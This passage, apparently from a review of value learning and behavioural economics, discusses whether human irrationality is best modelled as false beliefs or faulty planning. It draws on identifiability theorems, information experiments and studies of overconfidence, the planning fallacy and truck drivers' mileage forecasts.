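The conjecture is the most disputed part of the argument. The evidence for it shows that a sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture also requires that explanation to be more complicated than the policy, which covers everything a person would do in every possible situation. The shortest description of the policy may be to state what the person wants and how they plan, then run the planner. Each absurd explanation includes the policy, so it would then contain the sensible explanation, and a search for the shortest explanation would find the sensible one first. Critics add that physicists split the world into laws and initial conditions, and that preferring simple theories works well in physics even though equally absurd splits exist there.

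The reply is that physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments that nobody has run. The equivalent for a person is predicting their policy, and simplicity may be enough for that. Dividing the policy into wants and planning is a further step, and we can't check it by prediction. A sensible explanation also lets us calculate how far the person falls short of their own wants in each situation. Nobody has found a short way to calculate these shortfalls from the policy. If there isn't one, a program that gives both the policy and the shortfalls must be longer than one that gives the policy alone.

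This reply assumes part of what it needs to prove. If the critics are right, the calculation can be described briefly as finding the shortest program for the policy and looking at its parts. The dispute therefore depends on whether the shortest description of human behaviour is in terms of wants and planning, which neither side has shown. Even if it is, the reversed explanation is nearly as short. Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the two lengths are close, not which is shorter.

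Simplicity doesn't help much in choosing between a misbelief and the planner $D'$ either. Both explanations have to include $\hat{T}$, and they differ by little more than an instruction to ignore the truth. Simplicity helps more when one planning error, such as a low discount factor, could replace many separate misbeliefs.

### Two marks of a bias

Shah has suggested two reasons why we call something a bias instead of a want. One is that the person would be happy to lose it, provided the change had no bad side effects. Testing this requires asking people, or explaining the consequences of an action and seeing whether they still choose it. Shah doesn't consider this decisive, because when people's words and behaviour conflict, the behaviour may reflect what they really value.

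The other is that a bias appears in many situations where the person wants very different things. Suppose a modeller has watched someone do several tasks and inferred one planner for all of them and a reward function for each. Shah suggests preferring the planner that should make the reward function for the next task simple. This counts against the explanation that the man wants to do exactly what he does, because every new task would need a new list of his actions. If the modeller instead assumes he is short-sighted, they can reuse the same planner and add only that he wants healthy teeth or a pension.

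The reversed explanation passes this test, since wanting rotten teeth is just as simple. Shah would exclude it by assuming that people are closer to rational than to perfectly irrational in simple tasks. He thought the problem was less clear when a modeller tries to infer all of someone's values from all of their behaviour, and he called his own ideas for that case unsatisfying.

These marks help distinguish biases from wants, but they don't distinguish misbeliefs from planning errors. A man who overrates his chance of finishing tomorrow would be glad to know the right figure, just as an impatient man might be glad to become more patient. A false belief can also recur across goals, as the driver's belief about ice does.

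Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, although the theorem applies to human observers too. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how well others reason, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

### Counting the unknowns

Economists have reached a similar conclusion by counting. Rawat and Rust count the unknown numbers in a discount factor, a reward function and a set of beliefs when there are $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions:

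$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

A policy contains only $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of situations and $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 10 situations and 2 actions, it contains 10, the probability of choosing one of the two actions in each situation. But there are 191 unknowns to infer from it. These are the discount factor, 10 rewards (one per situation, each for one action relative to the other) and 180 believed probabilities. Each of the 20 combinations of situation and action could be followed by any of the 10 situations, and since those 10 probabilities have to add up to one, only nine of them are free.

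Most of the unknowns are beliefs, which helps explain why economists like to assume rational expectations. If the modeller also knows the discount factor, 10 unknowns remain for 10 numbers, and the rewards are identifiable. But this requires knowing or assuming the reward for one action in every situation, for example that it is zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour when circumstances change.

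They also give a reward function that always fits: the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. If a man waits 78 per cent of the time, waiting is worth −0.25 and starting is worth −1.51. Under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, the soft value of every situation is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is $\log 1 = 0$. Future situations therefore add nothing to the value of an action, and the discount factor and the beliefs drop out of the calculation. The modeller can give the man any beliefs and still reproduce everything he does.

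The randomness in people's choices can also be modelled in more than one way. Economists usually attribute it to passing tastes that the observer can't see, while much of machine learning treats it as a preference for varied behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts predict the same choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them.

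### Trading probability against value

An older problem in decision theory concerns overconfidence more directly. Suppose a football fan is indifferent between a ticket that pays 10 pounds if her team wins and one that pays 10 pounds if it doesn't. The team's real chance of winning is 40 per cent. She may believe the chance is 50 per cent and value money equally in both cases. Or she may know the real chance but value money 1.5 times as much when she has a win to celebrate, which would also make her indifferent, since 0.4 × 1.5 equals 0.6 × 1.

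Offering her more bets on the match won't help. Her choices depend on the probability of each outcome $s$ multiplied by the value $u(s,a)$ of what she gets, and for any other probabilities $q(s)$ above zero,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,a)\right]$$

If we change her beliefs from $p$ to $q$ and rescale her values to match, she makes the same choice from every set of bets. Decision theorists usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens. That may be reasonable for small bets on a stranger's coin, but not for a fan's bets on her own team or a patient's bets on recovery.

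Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which opposite desires, combined with different beliefs, lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the tens.

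The difference would be visible in how she decides, since she estimates her chances either from the cards or from Bob's manner. But an observer who looked inside her head would have to know which signals stood for the cards and which for Bob. It would be simpler to watch what she does when she knows his hand, although the observer would still have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

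### What known rewards can reveal

A modeller who knows what someone wants can infer that person's beliefs from their choices. Economists studying professional tennis, for example, could assume that a server wants to win the game. In the example with 10 situations, knowing the rewards and the discount factor still leaves 180 free numbers in the beliefs. Each task supplies 10 numbers, so the modeller needs at least 18 tasks, unless they restrict the possible beliefs as Reddy and colleagues did.

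Even 18 may be too few. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what a modeller could learn from seeing a perfect planner's best actions for *every* reward function of a given kind. Suppose first that rewards depend on the situation and the action. Two world models, $\hat{T}_1$ and $\hat{T}_2$, then lead to the same best actions for every reward function exactly when

$$\hat{T}_2(\cdot|s,a) = \left(\hat{T}_1(\cdot|s,a) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,e_s^{\top}(L - I)\right)L^{-1}$$

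for some invertible matrix $L$ whose rows each add up to one. Here $e_s$ is a list of zeros with a single one in the place for situation $s$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $L$ converts the value of each situation under one set of beliefs into its value under the other. If no believed probability is zero, the world models that fit form a family with $n(n-1)$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of situations. With 10 situations and 2 actions, this family has 90 dimensions, compared with 180 for all possible world models. Even infinitely many tasks would therefore leave many different sets of beliefs that fit equally well.

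An example with two situations illustrates such a family. Each month, two people are each either fit or unfit, and each either exercises or rests. Both have a monthly discount factor of 0.9. The table gives their beliefs about the chance of being fit next month.

| This month | Ann's belief | Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit, rests | 20% | 10% |
| Unfit, exercises | 80% | 43% |
| Fit, rests | 20% | 60% |
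| Fit, exercises | 80% | 93% |

Ben thinks exercise does only about half as much good as Ann thinks it does, but he also thinks fitness lasts, so being fit is worth more to him, by exactly enough to make up the difference. If Ann and Ben have the same rewards for exercising and resting when fit and unfit, they will exercise in the same months, whatever those rewards are. Batra's equations also imply that making them noisily rational wouldn't help us tell them apart, because they would make the same mistakes equally often.

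A different kind of reward would separate them, such as a bonus for exercising this month and being fit next month. If both are unfit now, Ann thinks exercising would give her an 80 per cent chance of earning the bonus, and Ben thinks it would give him a 43 per cent chance. Batra proves that rewards which depend on what happens next identify the believed probabilities in every situation where the person has a choice, and almost always identify the rest. Rewards that depend only on the current situation reveal the least. They could show that Ann and Ben both think exercise helps, but not how much.

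These results assume perfect planning and a complete set of reward functions. Real data come from a few tasks, and Batra leaves open how much a few well-chosen tasks would reveal.

### Several environments

Observing behaviour in more than one environment can help identify what a person wants. In a single environment, a modeller can move part of a reward from a later situation to an earlier one without changing what the person should do. In a new environment, where the same actions have different consequences, the original and altered rewards usually lead to different behaviour. Rawat and Rust report a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments identifies rewards up to a constant. They also report that observing people with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. But the modeller has to know what people believe in each environment.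 If someone keeps acting on an old belief after the world has changed, the modeller may mistake this for a change in what they want.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment from behaviour in an old one is also risky. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how patients respond to each. They then imagine giving the patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything anyone has observed but predict different results for these new patients. By the equations in the example, one predicts success rates of 20 and 80 per cent for the two treatments, and the other predicts 80 and 40. An observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose, even though its beliefs about its original patients are all correct.

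### Several goals

Giving someone many different goals can reveal much more about their beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place, then taking a certain action, then reaching another place. They assume that its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They then prove that its choices determine every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

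$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent is perfect ($\delta = 0$) and the true probability is 50 per cent, goals of 51 steps determine that probability to within 10 percentage points, and goals of 5,001 steps to within 1 percentage point.

Their method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. We could do something similar to find out what a woman believes about a biased coin. We let her choose whether to win a prize if ten tosses give more than six heads or if they give six or fewer. We then repeat the offer with different numbers of heads. The number at which she switches shows roughly how likely she thinks heads is, and more tosses give a more precise answer.

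The method also worked for simulated agents that broke its assumptions. In an environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the result to agents that can't see everything around them.

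So far, the method recovers the truth, because an agent can't succeed at so many goals without learning how its environment works. Someone who does well at a wide range of long tasks therefore can't be badly wrong about the common events in them, although they may be wrong about rare ones.

Richens and colleagues also show how to recover beliefs that may be false. They assume that the agent does well according to its own world model, rather than in reality. The same method then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. The agent doesn't have to plan perfectly, as long as its plans are not too much worse than the best ones according to its model. This is the strongest reply to the claim that behaviour can't separate misbeliefs from planning errors, because it allows the agent to have both.

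The method has limits, however. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, no method can use its choices to put a useful bound on the transition probabilities. Extreme myopia can therefore hide what a person believes. An experimenter would also have to give a person a great many goals and be sure the person was really pursuing each one. And if someone knows the truth but has the planner $D'$, the method will return the false picture $\hat{T}$, because that is the picture their behaviour fits. To find out whether they believe it, the experimenter would have to ask them.

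### Whether people have separate beliefs, wants and planners

All these results assume that a person has wants, beliefs and a planner. Some critics doubt that human decisions divide up this way. Suppose a colleague points out a flaw in a tool that a man plans to build. If his beliefs and wants were separate, he would lower his estimate of how well the tool will work, then consider whether it was still worth building. In practice, he may find the criticism unconvincing because he is fond of the idea. People often treat evidence against their political views the same way.

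A modeller can add a correction for each such bias, but critics suspect that a model that needs so many corrections has the wrong parts. They also argue that keeping beliefs separate from wants takes more thought than people can manage, because they would have to check new evidence against every picture of the world they might hold. On this view, people can separate the two for a particular question with effort, but they usually don't.

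The critics must mean that the parts don't stay the same, not that the division is impossible, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any wants, some planner fits both. If the critics are right, the beliefs that explain what a man does when he wants one thing won't explain what he does when he wants another. Researchers can test this by changing what people want while keeping their information the same, and vice versa.

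Golub and colleagues' experiment, in which monkeys steered a cursor, is evidence for a separate world model. The rule that the researchers estimated from some trials explained the errors in others, and it changed when the cursor began to behave differently. The case of the man with the tool is weaker evidence against a separate world model than it seems. If his estimate always rises predictably with his fondness for an idea, the optimism formula in Chan and colleagues' catalogue can describe him with a single number.

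Other findings are harder to fit into separate parts of a model. Eckstein and colleagues found that a person's learning rate in one task didn't predict their rate in another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, which suggests that some wants are not stable enough to go into a reward function. Anchoring raises the same difficulty. If a high number makes a woman offer more for a box of chocolates, she may have changed her mind about what it is worth, come to want it more, or adjusted too little from that number. A modeller can choose any of these explanations, but she would have offered a different price after a lower number, and nothing in her behaviour shows which price reflects what she wants.

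## Where the two placements predict different behaviour

A false belief and a planning error can explain the same choice but predict different ones when the stakes, the odds or the person's information change. Modellers can use these differences to test which explanation is right, although each test can give the wrong answer.

### A safe route and a short one

Suppose Clara and David each choose between two routes. The safe route always gives a reward of 6. The short route gives 10 if they get through and nothing if they don't. Both take the short route, even though its true chance of success is one half, which makes its average reward only 5.

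Clara takes it because she believes that it succeeds 73 per cent of the time. David knows that the true chance is 50 per cent, but when he plans he gives good outcomes too much weight. He follows the optimism formula from Chan and colleagues with a strength of 0.1, so the weight he gives to success is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.1 \times 10}}{0.5\,e^{0.1 \times 10} + 0.5\,e^{0}} = 0.73$$

The short route therefore seems equally good to both, so no number of trips at these payoffs would show which one has the false belief. We can now cut every payoff to a quarter of its size.

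| Payoffs | Safe route | Short route, to Clara | Short route, to David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 7.31 | 7.31 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.41 |

Clara's belief doesn't depend on the payoffs, so she still takes the short route. David's optimism shrinks with the payoffs, so the weight he gives to success falls to 0.56 and he takes the safe route. He switches once the payoffs fall below about 41 per cent of their original size.

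In practice the difference would be harder to see, because smaller payoffs also make noisy choices more random. Under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, Clara would take the short route 58 per cent of the time at the lower payoffs, and David would take it 48 per cent of the time. A modeller would need to watch about 180 choices to tell them apart reliably. The test also assumes that a quarter of the money is worth a quarter as much to them.

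Even a clear result would not prove that David has a planning error. Eva, a wishful thinker, believes whatever the optimism formula gives. She thinks the short route succeeds 73 per cent of the time with 10 at stake, and 56 per cent with 2.5 at stake. She makes the same choices as David at every payoff, although only she has false beliefs about the route.

A modeller could separate them by asking for a forecast and paying for accuracy. One common scheme deducts the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who believes the chance of success is 50 per cent loses 0.25 on average by saying so and 0.30 by saying 73 per cent, so the honest answer earns more. At the full payoffs, David should answer 50 per cent, and Clara and Eva should answer 73 per cent.

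This works only if David leaves his optimism out of the forecast. If he applies the formula to every decision, the 10 he hopes to collect will influence this one too, and he will report about 73 per cent although he knows the chance is lower. Asking about a stranger's trip removes that influence, so David would answer 50, but so would Eva, because she has nothing to gain from a stranger's success. The stranger's trip would then distinguish Clara from the other two, but no paid forecast could distinguish David from Eva.

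### Six tests and how they mislead

Changing the payoffs is one way of changing the person's goal. The table adds five other tests and gives the simplest prediction for each.

| Test | If a belief is false | If the planner is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | The same false probability explains every choice | The same faulty rule explains every choice, but the apparent belief may vary |
| Change the environment | The person keeps acting on the old belief | The person responds to the new odds, but in a distorted way |
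| Tell the person the truth | The choice improves | The choice stays the same |
| Give feedback | The error shrinks with experience | The error persists |
| Ask for a forecast | The forecast is wrong | The forecast is right |
| Offer a commitment | The person sees no need for it | The person may pay for it |

Suppose a landslide reduces the short route's true chance of success to 30 per cent. If Clara keeps her old belief, she still takes the short route. Once David hears about the landslide, his weight on success falls to 0.54, which makes the short route worth 5.4 to him, so he takes the safe one. But the same news could lead Clara to lower her estimate, and if she switches too, the modeller learns little.

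Telling Clara that the true chance is 50 per cent should make her take the safe route, but it shouldn't change what David does, because he already knows it. However, Clara may doubt the figure, or accept it for the average traveller but not for herself. She would then keep taking the short route and look like someone with a planning error. Conversely, someone who knew the odds but planned with a simplified picture that left out the risk of failure may change routes because the message reminded them of it. An improvement after hearing the truth therefore doesn't prove that the person was ignorant.

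Feedback can take a long time to correct a false belief. Suppose Clara's belief is as firm as if she remembered eleven trips, eight of them successful. If half of her later trips succeed, she will need sixteen of them to bring her estimate below 60 per cent, where the safe route becomes the better choice. With a belief ten times as firm, she would need roughly ten times as many. Someone who wrongly thinks the short route is hopeless may never try it and never find out. A false belief can last long enough to look like a fault in the planner. Practice can also improve planning, so an error that shrinks with experience need not have been a false belief.

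Commitments are most useful for detecting changing preferences. A week before the man with the tax return has to choose how to spend his evening, a friend offers to hold 20 pounds of his money and return it only if he starts the paperwork that evening. If he believes waiting leaves him an 80 per cent chance of finishing, he has no reason to agree. If he knows he will give in to temptation and regret it, he may accept. But if he is naive about his own temptation, he will also refuse, so a refusal does little to distinguish a false belief from a planning error. An acceptance suggests both a planning error and a correct belief about it.

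### An information experiment with college students

Economists often combine several of these tests in an *information experiment*. They ask people what they believe and what they intend to do, tell them some facts, and then ask again. Wiswall and Zafar (2015) used this method in *Determinants of College Major Choice* to study how expected pay affects students' choice of major. They couldn't learn this from choices alone, because a student may choose business for the salary or because she enjoys it.

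In 2010, 488 students at New York University completed a 90-minute online survey. They estimated what they would earn at age 30 if they graduated in each of four groups of subjects or dropped out. They also gave the probability of each outcome and guessed what graduates earn on average. The survey then showed them the true averages and repeated the questions about their own future, so the two sets of answers were only minutes apart.

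On average, students overestimated the pay of women with degrees in economics or business by 31 per cent. For women with degrees in engineering or computing, one student in ten guessed at least 33 per cent too high, and another one in ten guessed at least 46 per cent too low.

Seeing the true figures only slightly changed what students expected to earn themselves. Those who had underestimated average pay in a subject by 10 per cent raised their own expected pay by about 0.8 per cent. Such a small change may have been reasonable, since students knew things about their own abilities that a national average leaves out. Even so, a modeller can't assume people will adopt a true figure just because they have read it.

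Wiswall and Zafar then estimated the effect of expected pay on the choice of subject in two ways. When they compared different students, those who expected to earn 1 per cent more in a subject, relative to the humanities, had about 1.6 per cent higher odds of choosing it. When they compared each student's answers before and after they received the information, a 1 per cent rise in expected pay increased the odds by only 0.15 per cent, an estimate not clearly different from zero. Leaving out the largest revisions raised it to 0.275 per cent. The two results probably differ because students who enjoy a subject also expect to earn more in it. A modeller who only compared students would mistake much of this enjoyment for an interest in money.

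Comparing a student with herself removes the influence of anything that stays constant during the survey. Wiswall and Zafar call these constant influences taste, and conclude that they matter more than pay. They note that taste includes the cost of changing subjects, which may explain why first- and second-year students responded nearly twice as strongly as the whole sample. But it would also include any constant fault in planning, such as a habit of neglecting salaries ten years away. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of beliefs about pay, but does not separate wants from planning errors. Wiswall and Zafar estimate that the information was worth as much to the average student as a rise in earnings of at least 5.6 per cent, but their model assumes that students choose what is best for them given their beliefs.

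Besides correcting students' beliefs about pay, the information may also have made them care more about pay or changed their ideas about what the jobs are like. Random answering is a less serious worry, because students in a control group who answered twice without new information gave nearly the same answers both times. The main limitation is that the students only reported how likely they were to choose each subject, and they could revise that probability without committing to a choice.

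Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*, checked real decisions. They surveyed customers of an online bank and told half of them that past stock market returns had barely predicted later ones. These customers revised their expectations. When the market crashed months later, at the start of the Covid pandemic, their share purchases also shifted in the direction the information implied. This is better evidence that a false belief affected what people did.

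### The gap between stated beliefs and actions

A forecast can show which belief produced a choice only if people act on the beliefs they report. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, found that investors do, but weakly. They surveyed clients of the American investment company Vanguard and compared 46,419 responses with the clients' holdings. Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

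In a standard model of investment, the proportion of a portfolio in shares should be

$$\frac{E[R] - R_f}{\theta\,\mathrm{Var}[R]}$$

Here $E[R]$ is the return the investor expects from shares, $R_f$ is the return on a safe investment, $\mathrm{Var}[R]$ measures how much share returns vary, and $\theta$ is the investor's dislike of risk. With a typical $\theta$ of 4 and a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, one extra point of expected return should add 6.25 points to the proportion in shares, about nine times what investors actually added. Explaining the difference by a strong dislike of risk would require a $\theta$ of about 36. But an investor with that $\theta$ who expected shares to return 6 points more than a safe investment would keep less than 5 per cent of their money in shares, while the average respondent kept 67.5 per cent.

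Some of the gap comes from careless or imprecise answers. The survey measured each investor's expectation in two ways, and when Giglio and colleagues used both to correct for random error, the response rose from 0.7 to about 1.2 points. The response was larger among investors who traded often, checked their accounts often or felt very confident in their forecasts. For investors with all three traits, it reached 3.6 points, though this estimate is imprecise. Changes in belief did not predict when people traded, but helped predict what they bought or sold when they did. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from inattention and delay, which a modeller would put in the planner.

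A gap between belief and action remains even when nothing delays the decision. In *Insensitive Investors*, Charles, Frydman and Kilic (2022) showed participants an asset's past payments, then asked them on a single screen how likely various future payments were and how much they would pay for the next one. When the payment they expected rose by 1 per cent, the price they offered rose by only 0.63 per cent. When the researchers gave new participants the same probabilities as facts, the price rose by 0.87 per cent.

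Charles and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how to turn a belief into a price, so they stay close to a default. A traveller deciding whether to take the short route could do something similar. Suppose she forecasts a 65 per cent chance of success but moves only 63 per cent of the way from a default of 50 per cent towards that forecast. She will act as if the chance were 59 per cent and take the safe route, while a modeller who relied on her forecast would expect her to take the short one.

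This also complicates the test of telling people the truth. The second group in the experiment had the same probabilities as the first but acted on them more fully, so someone who hears an official figure may change their behaviour even if it matches what they already believed. According to the abstract of the published version of *Insensitive Investors*, expectations and actions are more closely linked when the expectations are closer to rational. People's forecasts may therefore be least useful as a guide to their actions when their beliefs are most mistaken.

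People may also act on beliefs that their forecasts don't capture. Liu and Palmer, in *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?*, found that people's beliefs about past rises in house prices predicted whether they invested in property, even after accounting for their forecasts of future prices. If someone gives a correct forecast and then makes a bad choice, the error may be in the planner, or the person may have acted on a different belief from the one they reported.

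### Testing a user with forced failures

Feedback offers a way to test people without asking them for a forecast. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when an AI system could use feedback to detect a bias in its user. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. A biased user misperceives some results but updates their beliefs correctly on what they perceive. In each round, the user draws a random guess of each option's success probability from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. The AI system sees only the choices.

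The simplest bias in the model stays the same whatever the user believes. The user perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then appears to have a rate of

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at the rates $\nu$, if both start with the same beliefs. For example, if Clara remembers all her successes but recalls 46 per cent of her failures as successes, she is as likely to make any given sequence of choices as a traveller with an accurate memory on a route that works 73 per cent of the time. In simulations, programs trained on 10,000 histories of each kind identified the biased users no better than chance.

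The theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know how often the options really succeed. When the researchers also showed a simulated observer the real results, it learned to tell the two kinds of user apart. A modeller who knows that the short route works only half the time could notice Clara's mistake in the same way.

The other bias in the model is confirmation bias. The more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to see a failure as a success. In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, a user with this bias settled permanently on an option that worked half the time, although another worked 80 per cent of the time.

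To detect confirmation bias, the AI system makes the user's preferred option fail every time. Suppose the user is initially as confident as someone who has seen five successes and one failure. After $m$ forced failures, an unbiased user will estimate the option's success rate at $5/(6+m)$. A user who saw every failure as a success will estimate it at $(5+m)/(6+m)$. After sixteen failures, these estimates are 23 and 95 per cent, so the unbiased user will probably have switched to another option and the biased one will not. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, a finite number of forced failures can make the chance of misidentifying the user as small as desired. Their formula guaranteed this after 260 failures in their main example, but sixteen were enough in the simulations. When users were free to leave the failing option, the test took 27 rounds.

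These numbers are low partly because the simulated bias was so extreme. At the start of the test, the biased user would mistake a failure for a success more than 999 times in 1,000. With weaker biases, the two kinds of user behave more alike, and some tests had still not separated them after 600 rounds. The test can also miss the simpler bias completely, because a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures will see forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

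Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they consider sixteen failures in a row far too disruptive for ordinary use. They argue that researchers should never fabricate results, but use real evidence in low-stakes tests that people have agreed to.

Even with willing participants, the test would not show whether a bias is a planning error or a false belief. Both kinds of simulated user choose by the same rule, so if one of them persists with a failing option, the cause must be a false belief. But a real person might persist out of habit while knowing that the option keeps failing. To distinguish habit from false belief, the researchers would have to ask the person how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and the answer would have all the problems that forecasts have.

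## Overconfidence: the human evidence

If overconfidence comes from a false belief, people's forecasts should be wrong as well as their choices. Researchers have tested this by asking students, truck drivers and shop managers to predict how they would do, then comparing their predictions with the results. But psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for the others.

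### Three errors with one name

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. *Overestimation* means overrating one's own performance or chance of success, like a student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three. *Overplacement* means overrating oneself relative to others, like a student who thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. *Overprecision* means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people questions such as how long the Nile is, and request ranges that are 90 per cent likely to contain the answers, fewer than half of the ranges contain them.

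By these definitions, all three are false beliefs. But a fault in weighing outcomes could produce similar choices. Someone who knows he will probably fail may go ahead because he gives success too much weight. Someone who knows a journey time is uncertain may still plan as if the most likely time were certain, much as in the illusion-of-control formula. Someone who enters a contest she will probably lose may think she is better than the others, give too much weight to the prize, or just enjoy competing. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes a similar point about young people, who seem to take more risks than older people, perhaps only because they mind risk less.

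Many studies can't separate the errors. About three quarters of studies of overestimation ask people how sure they are of single answers, such as whether absinthe is a drink or a precious stone. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each answer but right 70 per cent of the time has both overestimated her performance and been too certain of her answers.

Moore and Healy avoided this by asking about scores on whole quizzes. They gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each and paid them for accurate predictions. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The last column shows how much they overrated themselves relative to that participant, after subtracting the real difference in scores.

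| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overrated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they did the opposite. Moore and Healy explain this without any faulty reasoning. Suppose a student expects to score $m$ and leaves the quiz with the feeling that she scored $y$. She knows that such feelings are unreliable, so her best estimate lies between the two:

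$$\text{estimate} = w\,m + (1-w)\,y$$

$w$ should be larger when the feeling is less reliable. If she expected 5, scored 1 and has $w = 0.2$, she will estimate 1.8 on average. She knows less about how other people did, so for them she might use $w = 0.5$ and estimate 3. She then overrates her score and underrates her rank. If she scores 9 instead, she will estimate 8.2 for herself and 7 for others, so she underrates her score and overrates her rank.

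On this account, overestimation and overplacement are misbeliefs that a sensible person could form from limited information. They change direction with the difficulty of the task, so a modeller who gave everyone a fixed amount of overconfidence would mispredict people's beliefs about easy tasks. The students saw their real scores after every quiz, but their estimates did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds. We would expect this if the error came from not knowing how hard the next quiz would be.

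Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty and in every round. On average, students were 90.5 per cent confident that their ranges contained the actual score, but the ranges contained it only 73.1 per cent of the time. Information raised this hit rate from 55.1 per cent before students took a quiz to 85.6 per cent afterwards. Moore and Healy's theory does little to explain why people are too certain.

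### Students who finish late

The planning fallacy is a form of overestimation, because people who expect to finish a task sooner than they do are overrating their own performance. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only 30 per cent finished by their predicted date. When the researchers told them to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

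The students seem to have been reporting forecasts rather than hopes. In another study, students said they were 74 per cent sure of finishing their academic projects by the time they predicted, but 37 per cent of the projects met that time. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

Most students have been late before, but they don't learn from it. To find out why, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74 per cent of their thoughts were about the future, mostly plans in which nothing went wrong, and only 7 per cent were about past projects. When the researchers asked about an occasion when they had finished late, the students tended to blame something temporary that applied only to that project. They did this less when explaining a friend's lateness.

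The researchers then tried to make students use their experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. One group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. Another group also worked out when they would finish this time if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error |
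|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past did not help until students connected it to the task, which removed the bias. Individual predictions were still no more accurate, because students were now about as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early.

The correction also had no clear effect on when they did the work. This matters for where to put the bias. The tutorial took about an hour, so students who expected to finish on day five and finished on day seven can't have been wrong mainly about the amount of work. They were wrong about when they would get round to it. Their forecast was a false belief about their own future behaviour, and correcting it left that behaviour as it was. If the delay was a mistake at all, its cause was probably in the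 planner. (It may not have been a mistake, since the students gained nothing by finishing early.)

People seem to do better when they predict for others. In the last of the five studies, observers overestimated how long other students would take, and they made more use of those students' past experience. *Backward planning* reviews later research, which has found that people underestimate their own completion times in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

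### Truck drivers who expect too many miles

The students made one or two predictions each, whereas *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) tracked weekly predictions by 895 newly trained American truck drivers for up to two years. The company paid the drivers by the mile, and every week they received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to drive the following week. At first, drivers overpredicted by about 500 miles a week, or a quarter of the average distance. After 100 weeks they still overpredicted by 150 to 200 miles. Individual drivers did not always err in the same direction, and about a third of the predictions were too low.

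Drivers answered only 28 per cent of the weekly questions, but adjusting for this made little difference. Hoffman and Burks also considered whether drivers were stating goals, or imagining a week without hold-ups. At another company, they randomly offered some of 272 drivers up to 10 dollars a week for accurate predictions, and later offered some of them up to 50. Neither payment had a significant effect. The estimates were imprecise, but they rule out the payments having removed the whole error, which averaged 250 miles.

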